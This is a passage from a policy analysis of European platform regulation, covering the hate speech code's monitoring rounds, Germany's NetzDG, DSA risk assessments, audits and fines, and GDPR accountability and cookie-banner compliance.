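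The Commission had its own evidence that the scores were too high. Its 2020 question-and-answer document mentions an EU-funded evaluation that used a very similar method outside the fifth round's monitoring period. Some companies had lower removal rates in that evaluation, by margins the Commission described as ranging from slight to significant.

Other projects had similar results. Between 2018 and 2020 a group of organisations called sCAN took part in two official rounds and ran two of its own, including INACH's joint exercise of May and June 2019, with 432 cases. Michalon used the group's own records to compare the share of posts that platforms removed within 24 hours in the official rounds and in the group's own. With few exceptions the share was higher in the official rounds, sometimes by a lot. In a 2021 "shadow" exercise, organisations from five countries found that the companies "did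 mostly worse" on its indicators than in the official round. From 2023 a larger project, SafeNet, sent notices all year round. It collected between 1,700 and 7,200 cases per platform, and most companies fell well short of the code's target.

Companies could have produced this pattern by gaming the test, putting extra reviewers on European notices for six weeks and moving them away afterwards, but there are other explanations. The five countries in the shadow exercise were not typical of the EU, and INACH itself cited the choice of countries to explain why Instagram did better there than in the official round. Part of the fieldwork took place during the pandemic, when platforms were dealing with many false medical claims. The posts were different each time, and hate speech is harder to recognise in some languages than in others. The testers also campaign for stricter moderation, and most of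 their funding for these projects came from the EU. INACH accepts some money from social media companies too, but limits each one to 20 per cent of its yearly income.

None of these alternatives explains the whole pattern well. Differences in countries, posts and dates should sometimes have favoured the unofficial tests, yet the official scores were higher in nearly every comparison. The sCAN comparison also uses the same measure for both tests and largely the same organisations. The platforms probably tried harder when they expected a test. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody assigned test dates at random or sent matching posts inside and outside the test window. A Commission official conceded to Michalon that companies probably know when a round is under way, but did not accept that this changes how they treat hate speech.

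If companies did add staff for the test, those staff still removed real posts. The published score is misleading only if it is taken to describe the other 46 weeks of the year. Spain's government covers more of the year by monitoring five platforms every month. In December 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Inclusion, the platforms removed 62 per cent of the posts it reported, close to the Commission's figure, but only 14 per cent within 24 hours.

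### Germany's fines

Germany also began with voluntary promises. In 2015 its justice ministry set up a task force with Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and paid jugendschutz.net, a youth protection body, to test the platforms. Its testing method later served as a model for the EU rounds. In the early 2017 test, YouTube removed 90 per cent of the criminal content that ordinary users reported, Facebook 39 per cent and Twitter 1 per cent. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, used these results to argue for a law.

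The Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied in full from January 2018 to social networks with more than 2 million registered users in Germany. A platform had to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful content generally within seven days. The law created no new speech offences and referred to about 20 existing ones, such as incitement to hatred. A platform that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report on them every six months.

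Under NetzDG, a company could be fined up to €50m for systematic failures, such as having no working complaints procedure, but not for a single wrong decision. The law therefore regulated the process for handling complaints, including deadlines for decisions, and set no limit on how much hate speech a platform could carry.

In the first reports, for January to June 2018, Twitter counted 264,818 complaints and YouTube 214,827 reported items. Facebook counted only 1,704 items, although it had far more German users than Twitter. The difference came from the design of the reporting tools. Twitter and YouTube had added a NetzDG option to the menu that users open to flag a post. Facebook put its NetzDG form on a separate page that was hard to find. It handled everything flagged through the ordinary button under its own rules, so its NetzDG statistics left out illegal posts that users had flagged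 in the usual way.

In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the law, fined Facebook €2m, about 20 minutes of the company's 2018 revenue. The office held that Facebook's report left out complaints made through the ordinary channel, and so gave the public a distorted picture of how much illegal content there was and how the company responded to it. Facebook replied that its reports complied with the law and that the law was unclear.

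The case resembles the invented company that met its incident target by changing what its staff recorded, although Facebook may have had other reasons, such as keeping one set of rules for the whole world. It also shows that a regulator can punish faulty reporting more easily than a failure to remove illegal posts. Before fining a platform for leaving illegal posts online, the Office had to obtain a court ruling that the posts were illegal and then show that the failures were systematic. It needed little more than Facebook's report and website to fine the company over the report. Its 2022 fines against the messaging service Telegram, of about €5m, were also for lacking a proper complaints channel and a contact address in Germany. The DSA replaced most of NetzDG in 2024.

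### Did the law reduce hate?

Unlike the EU code, NetzDG applied only in Germany, so economists could look for its effects on hate speech itself. In *Combating Online Hate Speech*, Andres and Slivko (2021) compared tweets from Germany with tweets from Austria, which shares the language and had no similar law until 2021. They used software to score each tweet for hatefulness. After the law took effect, German tweets about migration became less hateful relative to Austrian ones, and the number of hateful tweets fell. Tweets on other subjects did not change, so a general change in how Germans tweet is an unlikely cause. The study covers only one platform, and its result could reflect more cautious users as well as more deletions.

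Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, also found that posts became less hateful, and went on to examine violence. They measured how many people in each German town followed the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD, relative to the town's population. If online hate contributes to attacks on refugees, a law that reduces it should matter most where many people were exposed to it. They found that after NetzDG, anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1 per cent more for each standard deviation of far-right Facebook use. (A standard deviation is a measure of the typical spread between towns.)

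The effect is small. Attacks on refugees were already declining from their peak in 2015 and 2016, and the estimate is right only if attacks in towns with many and few AfD followers would have followed parallel trends without the law. Because the study compares towns, it also cannot measure how much the law reduced hate crime in Germany as a whole. Still, both studies suggest a modest improvement, and they measure what people posted or suffered, which the EU's seven monitoring rounds never did. The law regulated complaint handling, and its fines were rare and mostly about paperwork, but it seems to have reduced the harm somewhat. The possibility of a €50m fine may have been enough to make companies hire reviewers.

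### Over-removal

Critics of NetzDG expected it to make platforms delete legal posts. A platform could be fined for leaving illegal posts up but not for deleting legal ones, so the safest response to a doubtful post was to delete it. An early case seemed to confirm this. In January 2018 Twitter blocked the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic* after it parodied an AfD politician's remarks about Muslims. In 2021 the legislature amended the law so that users could ask a platform to reconsider a decision.

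The removal rates do not suggest that platforms deleted whatever anyone reported. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed 27 per cent of the items in its NetzDG report, Facebook 21 per cent and Twitter 11 per cent. The Commission drew a similar conclusion because platforms removed calls for violence more often than insults. But a low removal rate is weak evidence of accuracy. If only 5 per cent of complaints concerned illegal posts, a platform that removed 27 per cent would still be deleting many legal ones.

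Appeals give a rough idea of the error rate. Facebook received 1.1 million appeals about hate speech decisions worldwide in the first three months of 2019 and restored 130,000 pieces of content. That is equal to 12 per cent of the appeals and about 3 per cent of the 4 million pieces it removed that quarter. The true share of mistakes is probably higher, because many users do not appeal and Facebook was judging its own decisions by its own rules.

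The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, instead checked whether removed comments were illegal. For *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), it collected comments on large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, noted which ones later disappeared, and had lawyers assess them. Depending on the platform and country, between 87.5 and 99.7 per cent of the deleted comments were legal, with the highest shares in Germany. These figures include spam, which no hate speech law covers, and comments that the page's owner or the writer may have deleted rather than the platform. The shares were also high in France and Sweden, which had no equivalent of NetzDG, so most of these deletions probably had causes other than NetzDG.

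There is also evidence that platforms leave up hate speech they should remove. Appeals Centre Europe, a body that reviews platforms' decisions under the DSA, examined 1,400 cases in which platforms had left up content reported as hate speech. According to INACH's bulletin, it disagreed with the platform in 70 per cent of them. People bring only the cases they feel strongly about, so these cases, like Facebook's appeals, are not representative of all decisions. A platform can delete too many legal posts and leave up too many illegal ones at the same time, especially if its reviewers have only a few seconds for each post and do not know the language well. A deadline corrects neither mistake, and makes both more likely if the company meets it by reviewing faster instead of hiring more people.

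## Risk assessments and audits under the EU Digital Services Act

Every year, the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess what harm their services may cause, reduce that harm, and pay an outside firm to check whether they have complied. This is a process-based rule, and the European Commission first fined a company for a poor risk assessment in 2026, when it had its own evidence to compare with the company's account.

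### The yearly cycle

The duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. By early 2026 they covered 25 services, including Facebook, Wikipedia, Google Maps, the Chinese marketplaces Temu and AliExpress, and several pornography sites. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), where national regulators work with the Commission, describes the cycle in its second yearly report.

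Under Article 34, a company must identify and assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, operation and use of its service, including its algorithms. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections, public security, fundamental rights such as free expression, and the health and well-being of users, especially children. The company must make another assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks.

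Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has identified. The company must also consider how the measures affect users' rights, so that it does not, for example, fight disinformation by deleting legitimate political speech.

Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, whose conclusion on each obligation is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the audit opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend improvements (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The company then reports which recommendations it has carried out.

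Article 42 requires the company to publish the risk assessment, the audit and its response to the audit. The company has up to three months after receiving the audit report to do so, according to IEU Monitoring. The first audits were due in August and September 2024, a year after the duties took effect, and companies published them at the end of that year.

If a company breaks these rules, the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover.

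### Most platforms fail the audit

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the first two rounds of audits. KPMG itself audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in how the system is perceived. In 2024, 84 per cent of the 19 audits ended in a negative overall opinion, and in 2025, 19 of 23 (83 per cent) did. In 2025, the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Temu and another pornography site, XNXX, had not published an audit by December 2025.

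Results for individual obligations were much better than the overall opinions. The share of negative conclusions fell from 11 per cent in 2024 to 6 per cent in 2025, and the share of positive ones rose from 72 to 79 per cent. A few failures are evidently enough for a negative overall opinion. The most common failure in 2025 was not telling users promptly about a moderation decision and how to challenge it, and 43 per cent of the audits reached a negative conclusion on this obligation.

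A favorable audit is weak evidence that a service is safe. In 2025 Wikipedia had the highest share of negative audit conclusions of any platform, and Stripchat had none. But in March 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat was failing to keep children away from pornography. This comparison is a little unfair to the auditors. Both platforms' auditors gave one opinion per article, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation in the article, so Wikipedia's failures may look more numerous than they were. The Commission had also published new guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, possibly too late for Stripchat's auditor to apply them.

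Auditors mostly checked paperwork when they reviewed the risk assessments. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, examined all 19 audits from the first round, 17 of them by EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The auditors typically checked whether the platform had a documented process, had matched each risk to a safeguard, and had policies that met the formal requirements. Their recommendations also focused on process. At AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, auditors recommended clearer rules on when a new feature needs its own assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

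Other researchers found problems even in audits of simpler duties. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the same 19 services' audits and found significant difficulties in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms checked whether influencers can label paid posts as advertising. The auditors interpreted the rule differently, and some checked it more rigorously than others, but all eight platforms passed.

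### Pornhub's two negative audits

An auditor can still reject a platform's reasoning. Pornhub asks visitors to declare that they are adults but does not check their age across the whole site. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the company again refused to introduce site-wide checks in its latest risk assessment, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and put adult users' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

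Neither rating carried a penalty, because only the regulator can impose one. Between the two audits, the Commission reached a similar view in its preliminary findings against Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos. According to SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach*, it considered self-declared age, warnings and blurred pages ineffective at keeping children out. Engadget's *EU says Pornhub and others failed to stop minors accessing adult content* reports that the Commission also criticised the sites' risk assessments for giving too much weight to business concerns, such as reputational damage, and too little to the risks for children.

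PYMNTS reports that Pornhub's owner, Aylo, wants phones and computers, rather than websites, to verify age. The argument that age checks push children to less safe sites deserves an answer, because a count of children on Pornhub alone would improve even if they all moved to worse sites. The argument also suits Aylo, which would lose visitors to an age check. Whether or not the argument is right, Pornhub complied with the duty to assess the risk and publish the result, and children could still enter the site.

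### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting had also audited X in the first round, when it was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on a platform's handling of systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the data risks but could not produce it. FTI also objected that X counted its policy of leaving more borderline posts online, while showing them to fewer people, only as a safeguard, although leaving such posts up can also create risk.

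X refused to carry out the recommendations. It argued that the Commission was still investigating the same obligations, that their meaning was uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X hired BDO for the second round, and BDO followed industry guidance and gave no conclusion on obligations under investigation. In KPMG's count for that year, X received no negative conclusions on any obligation, but the overall opinion was still negative because of the number of open investigations.

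The guidance came from the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, auditors withheld opinions on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission has since found fault with all four on risk assessment and mitigation, with two of the findings made in the last weeks of 2026. The overlap arises partly because the auditors withheld opinions where the Commission already suspected a breach. Withholding them meant that the audits added least in the cases where a second opinion would have been most useful.

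### Three fines

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120m against X, for three breaches of transparency and design rules (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The decision did not address risk assessment. X sold its blue "verified" badge to anyone who paid, which misled users about who was behind an account. Its public archive of advertisements was incomplete and hard to use, and it obstructed researchers who wanted to study public posts. The Commission could establish these breaches without measuring harm, as Germany could in its case against Facebook.

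X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026 (Agence Europe, *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*). In July the Commission approved X's compliance plan, according to Eunews (2026). The wider investigation into illegal content and manipulation on X, which began in December 2023, continued. In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation, partly to find out whether X had assessed the risks of its AI tool Grok before adding it to the platform.

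In May 2026, the European Commission fined Temu €200 million, the first fine under the Act for an inadequate risk assessment. According to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own marketplace, and failed to examine whether its recommendations and paid influencers spread illegal products further.

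To find out how common such products were, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy goods from Temu as a mystery shopper. A "very high percentage" of the selected phone chargers failed basic safety tests. Many baby toys had parts that could come off and choke a child, or contained chemicals above the legal limit. Data from customs and product safety authorities also showed high rates of illegal goods in the categories they tested. The announcement gives no exact percentages, and the testers selected the products, so the results do not show what share of Temu's products is unsafe, but they were enough to show that Temu had seriously underestimated the risk.

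The European consumer organisation BEUC had complained about Temu much earlier, in May 2024, according to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*. In February 2025, BEUC published tests that found toys with up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first risk assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems.

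In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550m, the largest DSA fine until then. AliExpress had assessed its controls in more detail than Temu had, but it overrated them. According to the Commission's findings, reported in the Cyprus Mail, the company had not realistically compared the number of its human moderators with the number of listings they had to review. It also relied on a single measure of moderation, which could not show whether illegal products were kept off the site or came back in a slightly different form. In its own tests, the Commission found large numbers of illegal products still in circulation, some of which AliExpress had recommended or advertised to shoppers before removing them.

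The Commission also found that AliExpress had breached Article 35 because its safeguards did not work well enough. Counterfeits, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed on sale for weeks after AliExpress had identified them, and shops it had penalised kept trading. Sellers could avoid safety checks by listing a product in the wrong category, and could get around the system for checking that they had a brand's permission. These are clear examples of symbolic safeguards, since the controls existed but sellers could easily bypass them.

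AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. It told the Associated Press that it had invested substantial resources in assessing and reducing risks and was considering all options (Corder, 2026, *‘It is a failure by AliExpress’*). *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026) reports that the company planned to appeal and said it had worked to meet the Commission's "evolving expectations".

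### TikTok's feed and Meta's scam advertisements

Testing whether a stream of videos damages someone's mental health is harder than testing a charger. On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed draws users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm or body image. The investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because they were concerned that several hundred videos about dieting in a row might do harm even if a single one did not.

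*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that EU investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They did not need the algorithm. Officials said they had spent two and a half years building their investigative tools, and kept the test methods secret so that platforms could not game them, whereas the hate speech rounds have no such protection.

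TikTok had named some of these risks in its own assessments, but the Commission objected that it had not analysed them properly or set up safeguards that worked. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The findings followed two other sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in the same year, on addictive features such as endless scrolling and on the privacy of minors' accounts.

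The Meta case is a clear example of a company recording a risk without reducing it. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had been seen billions of times in the EU. Many used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures appearing to recommend an investment. Meta had identified the risk in its yearly reports, but the risk "remained largely unchanged" across the first four. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta lacked adequate measures to detect the fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk, and had not given users adequate tools to report them.

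The risk could have stayed the same even if Meta worked harder each year, because scammers also improve their methods. The Commission believes Meta failed to learn from experience, though Meta can still contest this. Stricter checks on advertisers would cost Meta some advertising revenue, so it had a stronger incentive to write about the problem than to solve it.

Three days earlier, the Commission had closed another part of its case against Meta without a fine. Meta promised easily accessible tools for reporting posts and challenging moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

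### How a duty to document became enforceable

The DSA's auditors mostly could not tell a real safeguard from a symbolic one, like the regulator that checked only documents in the invented example. The Commission avoided this problem by collecting evidence about the service. Once it had bought the chargers, it could compare Temu's estimate of the risk with a measured result and use the vague assessment as proof of a breach.

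The legal rule stayed process-based. The Commission fined Temu for failing to find out how many unsafe toys were on its site. It set no maximum share. This has an advantage over a fixed limit, because Temu could not have prepared by improving one published figure when the Commission was free to test other products, such as bicycle helmets instead of chargers. To be safe from such a test, a company has to look for the dangers on its own site before the regulator does, which is the purpose of Article 34.

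The AliExpress decision goes further towards an outcome-based rule. Article 35 requires effective measures, so evidence that a control fails can establish a breach even if the company has described the control in detail. The law still sets no numerical threshold for how effective controls must be.

The method depends on how easily someone can measure the result, as Coglianese and Lazer would expect. Outside testers can buy a toy and send it to a laboratory, so it makes sense that the first fines over risk assessments concerned marketplaces. Politics may be another reason. Albert describes the Commission as slow and cautious with systemic risks, partly because it expects retaliation from American technology companies and the Trump administration, whereas Temu and AliExpress are Chinese. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations, but the TikTok and Meta investigations will show whether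 the Commission is willing to fine a social media company on the same grounds.

### The platforms' case for flexible duties

Coglianese and Lazer's case for management-based rules fits the DSA well, because a map service, an encyclopaedia and a clothing marketplace pose few of the same risks. Specific requirements could also push platforms to remove legal posts, as critics of NetzDG feared. The companies therefore have an argument for wide discretion in how they assess and reduce risks.

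X, AliExpress and Temu have each argued, in some form, that the Commission fined them for missing a standard it had never written down. This argument has some force. Every year, the European Board for Digital Services must publish best practices for reducing risks, but in both of its reports so far it has listed what companies do without endorsing any of it. The Board also says that nothing in the 2026 report is guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35. KPMG attributes the many "positive with comments" audit conclusions on these articles to how broadly people can interpret them. The Commission accepted that the law was new when it set AliExpress's fine.

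A harder objection is that the Commission judges with hindsight. An honest assessment can turn out to be wrong, and if every wrong assessment is a breach, the duty to assess becomes a duty to guarantee the result. The Temu decision largely avoids this problem. Temu ignored evidence about its own service, including public reports and product tests, that a careful company could have obtained at little expense, for example by buying and testing some chargers. The Commission made a similar criticism of Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), published by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the Commission called that assessment "incomplete and arbitrary" because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence of how many children use its services. The hindsight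 objection is stronger for TikTok, because experts may reasonably disagree about how much harm its feed does.

More detailed guidance would reduce the uncertainty, but it could also lead companies to write more standard text. After the Commission published its guidelines on children in July 2025, most companies compared their measures with them in their 2026 reports. Meta described the guidelines as "fully integrated", and Snapchat added the risks that under-13s use its service and that criminals recruit children. These changes may be real improvements, or companies may have learned which words the regulator looks for. Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports do not address whether the companies are keeping users safe.

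### Slow cases and missing data

| Company | Case opened | Latest result | Time from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120m fine, December 2025 | 24 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550m fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta (scam advertisements) | April 2024 | Preliminary finding, December 2026 | 31 months |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200m fine, May 2026 | 19 months |

After a fine, the company still has to fix the problem. AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan. The Board then has a month to comment, and the Commission has another month to decide on the plan before setting a period for carrying it out. The remedy will therefore start at least 33 months after the case opened. The Commission considers the length of a breach when it sets a fine, which reduces the company's benefit from delay but does not help people who bought a dangerous product in the meantime.

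By KPMG's count in January 2026, the European Commission had sent 58 requests for information, which led to 15 investigations. Five of these had produced preliminary findings, and three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with the fine on X. A company that expected a symbolic risk assessment to go unpunished would have been right for most of the DSA's first three years.

It is also unclear whether the law has reduced harm. The Commission's announcements describe what it found on each service during the investigation but give no comparable figures from before the DSA. The published reports contain many numbers, but these often do not show whether harm has fallen. TikTok, for instance, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year but did not make clear what share of all AI-generated videos this was. The Commission could get a useful comparison for Temu by buying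 the same types of chargers and toys again once the company has changed its controls.

Platforms can measure the effect of their own safeguards much more precisely. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the report, TikTok had used about 10 per cent of its users as a control group, who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Such an experiment raises an ethical problem if the company already has reason to think the changes protect people. But comparing the two groups could show whether a safeguard works, which a regulator cannot learn from a description of it.

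## Accountability under the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to almost every organisation, large or small, that handles information about people in the EU. Organisations must follow its rules on personal data and be able to prove that they do, a duty known as accountability. The GDPR is older than the DSA and covers far more companies, so researchers have been able to compare how companies handled personal data before and after it took effect.

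### What a company has to prove

Article 5(1) sets out the principles. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a contract, and must use the data fairly and openly. It may collect data only for stated purposes and only as much as those purposes require. It must keep the data accurate and secure, and delete them when it no longer needs them. Article 5(2) makes the company responsible for complying with these principles and requires it to be "able to demonstrate" that it does.

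Four later articles spell out this duty. Article 24 requires technical and organisational measures that suit the risk. Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into a product from the design stage, with default settings that use only the data the product needs. Article 30 requires a company to keep a written record of why it uses personal data, whose data it is and who receives it. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any use of data that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe the planned use, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, analyse the risks and set out measures against them. If the risk would still be high, the company must consult the regulator before it starts.

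A company can break the documentation rules without otherwise misusing data. In 2020 Finland's regulator fined a water company, Kymen Vesi, €16,000 for tracking employees' vehicles without an impact assessment. This was an offence whether or not the tracking harmed anyone.

### An outcome rule without a meter

Lawyers disagree about whether this is a process-based or an outcome-based rule. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call data protection law outcome-based, because a company must meet its principles and, in theory, the reason for failing does not matter. Regulators have taken this position when organisations blamed their software. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the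 Dutch regulator held it responsible for using the system.

Reed and colleagues, whose project Microsoft funds, add that the duty is only "ostensibly absolute". Regulators publish guidance and tend to be lenient with companies that follow it. Regulators mainly expect companies to have a governance system, which can reduce risk but not eliminate it, so a severe penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. Reed and colleagues argue that in practice the standard is closer to "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but less than a guarantee.

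Regulators can measure emissions with an instrument, but they have to make a legal judgement about whether a company has collected more data than it needs, often using the company's own documents as evidence. This is why so much compliance work consists of documentation, even though most of the law's principles concern what happens to the data.

A company that breaches the law's principles risks a fine of up to €20m or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are half as high for failures in record-keeping, impact assessments or data protection by design. But Article 5 makes accountability one of the principles, so a company that cannot demonstrate compliance with the others faces the higher limit.

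In September 2026 the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2026), fined Google €403m over location data. It found that Google had processed data unlawfully or unfairly in two features. For a third, which helps Android phones determine their position more accurately, it found that Google could not demonstrate that its processing was lawful, fair and transparent. A regulator that can rely on the duty to demonstrate compliance does not have to prove unlawful processing from evidence that only the company holds.

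This reduces but does not remove the advantage a company gains from knowing its own risks better than the regulator does. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence a regulator can use against the company, while a company that monitors little can more plausibly claim ignorance. A company may therefore keep enough records to appear responsible but avoid looking for serious problems.

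### Documented effort after a breach

In July 2019 the media reported that hackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency's computers and that personal data about millions of people had appeared online. Many of them sued the agency for compensation because they feared that someone would misuse their data. A Bulgarian court asked the EU Court of Justice how to judge the agency's security.

Under the Court's ruling of December 2023, documented effort has some value but is not automatically enough. According to the legal journal eucrim, national courts may not assume that security was inadequate just because hackers got in. They must assess the security measures case by case, and the organisation must prove that they were appropriate. The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) writes that an expert's report is not always sufficient proof. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court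 in Case C-340/21* (2023), the Court also held that fear that personal data will be misused can itself count as damage.

Under this ruling, good safeguards can protect a company from liability even if they fail, but extensive paperwork should not protect a company whose safeguards were poor. In the employment cases Edelman studied, American judges often accepted a policy without asking whether it worked, but a European judge who follows the ruling has to ask. This difference will matter only if national courts have enough technical expertise to recognise weak security behind convincing paperwork.

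### Privacy officers and the engineers below them

Researchers who interviewed people inside companies reached different conclusions about whether privacy offices change anything. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan gave the more hopeful account in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. In the United States and Germany, they found senior officers who helped shape strategy and made business units take responsibility for privacy. In France and Spain, officers concentrated more on meeting regulators' formal requirements. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the American result partly to broad legal duties, an active regulator and public attention to data breaches. They argue that a vague duty can give a privacy officer room to demand more than the legal minimum.

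Ari Waldman, a law professor, questioned how far that influence reached. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers, other technologists, and lawyers who draft privacy notices. He found that privacy barely figured in the engineers' design work, and that those who considered it often understood it narrowly, for example as security or as giving users notice.

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman used Edelman's theory of symbolic structures to explain the gap, drawing on interviews and material from companies that sell compliance software. He argued that policies, training sessions, audits and paper trails had come to stand in for actual protection of people's data. Impact assessments could become checklists that staff completed to create a record. Software vendors added to the problem because their engineers turned the law into forms and dashboards. A customer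 might treat completing these as compliance even if the software covered only part of the law. His book *Industry Unbound* (2021) extended the argument with internal documents and interviews with scores of technology workers.

Neither study used a random sample of interviewees. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out leaders in the profession, who are likely to run better programmes than most and may overestimate their influence. Waldman's interviews came mainly from the American technology industry, so they cannot show how common symbolic compliance is among European companies. Both accounts may be accurate, since a privacy chief can influence strategy while an engineer three levels down never hears from the privacy office. Neither study measured how much data the companies collected.

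A survey published in 2024 by the Austrian campaign group noyb suggests that the problem is widespread in Europe too. Of over 1,000 data protection professionals, 74 per cent thought a regulator who visited an average company would find "relevant violations". People who choose to answer a campaign group's survey may be unusually critical, but these respondents work in the offices that are supposed to prevent such violations.

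A regulator can make a company take a risk assessment more seriously. In 2023 the British data protection regulator, which enforces a similar law, provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of My AI, the chatbot in its Snapchat app, particularly for children. The regulator closed the case in 2024 after Snap had reviewed the risks more thoroughly and shown that it had put safeguards in place, but it did not publish a measurement of whether children were safer.

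### Cookie banners

Cookie banners are easier to test. Under EU rules, a website generally needs consent before it stores cookies for advertising, and the GDPR requires this consent to be freely given and unambiguous. Anyone can visit a website, refuse consent, and check which cookies it still stores.

For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading consent tools. Only 11.8 per cent met three minimum conditions: consent was explicit, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no optional box was ticked in advance. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the result gives websites a commercial reason to hide the button.

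Even a well-designed banner may have little effect on tracking. Célestin Matte and colleagues tested 560 European websites for *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020) and found 27 that recorded consent after the visitor had refused. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), by Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues, covered about 97,000 websites. Of those that offered a way to refuse, 65.4 per cent probably collected data after a refusal, which would make their refusal button a symbolic safeguard. The two figures measure different things, because Matte and colleagues checked the consent signal that the website recorded, while Bouhoula and colleagues used software to estimate the purpose of its cookies. The software makes mistakes, but probably not enough to account for most of the 65.4 per cent.

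Enforcement can change the design of a cookie banner. France's regulator fined Google €150m and Facebook €60m at the turn of 2022, under cookie rules separate from the data protection law, because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. A few months later, Google began giving its European banners a button that lets users refuse everything in one click.

### Tracking before and after 2018

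Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked how many outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 leading websites each used. The number fell by 15 per cent just after the GDPR took effect but returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. The vendor market also became 17 per cent more concentrated in the short term, because websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones such as Google. The number may have recovered because websites expected strict enforcement and then saw little of it, but the study cannot rule out other causes, such as general growth in online advertising.

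In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz used data from a company that tracks visitors to travel websites. They compared websites affected by the GDPR with similar ones elsewhere and found that the company could observe 12.5 per cent fewer consumers on the affected sites, evidently because some people used their new right to refuse tracking. The company could follow the remaining visitors for longer, possibly because privacy-conscious people who used to delete their cookies, and so looked like a series of new visitors, had now opted out.

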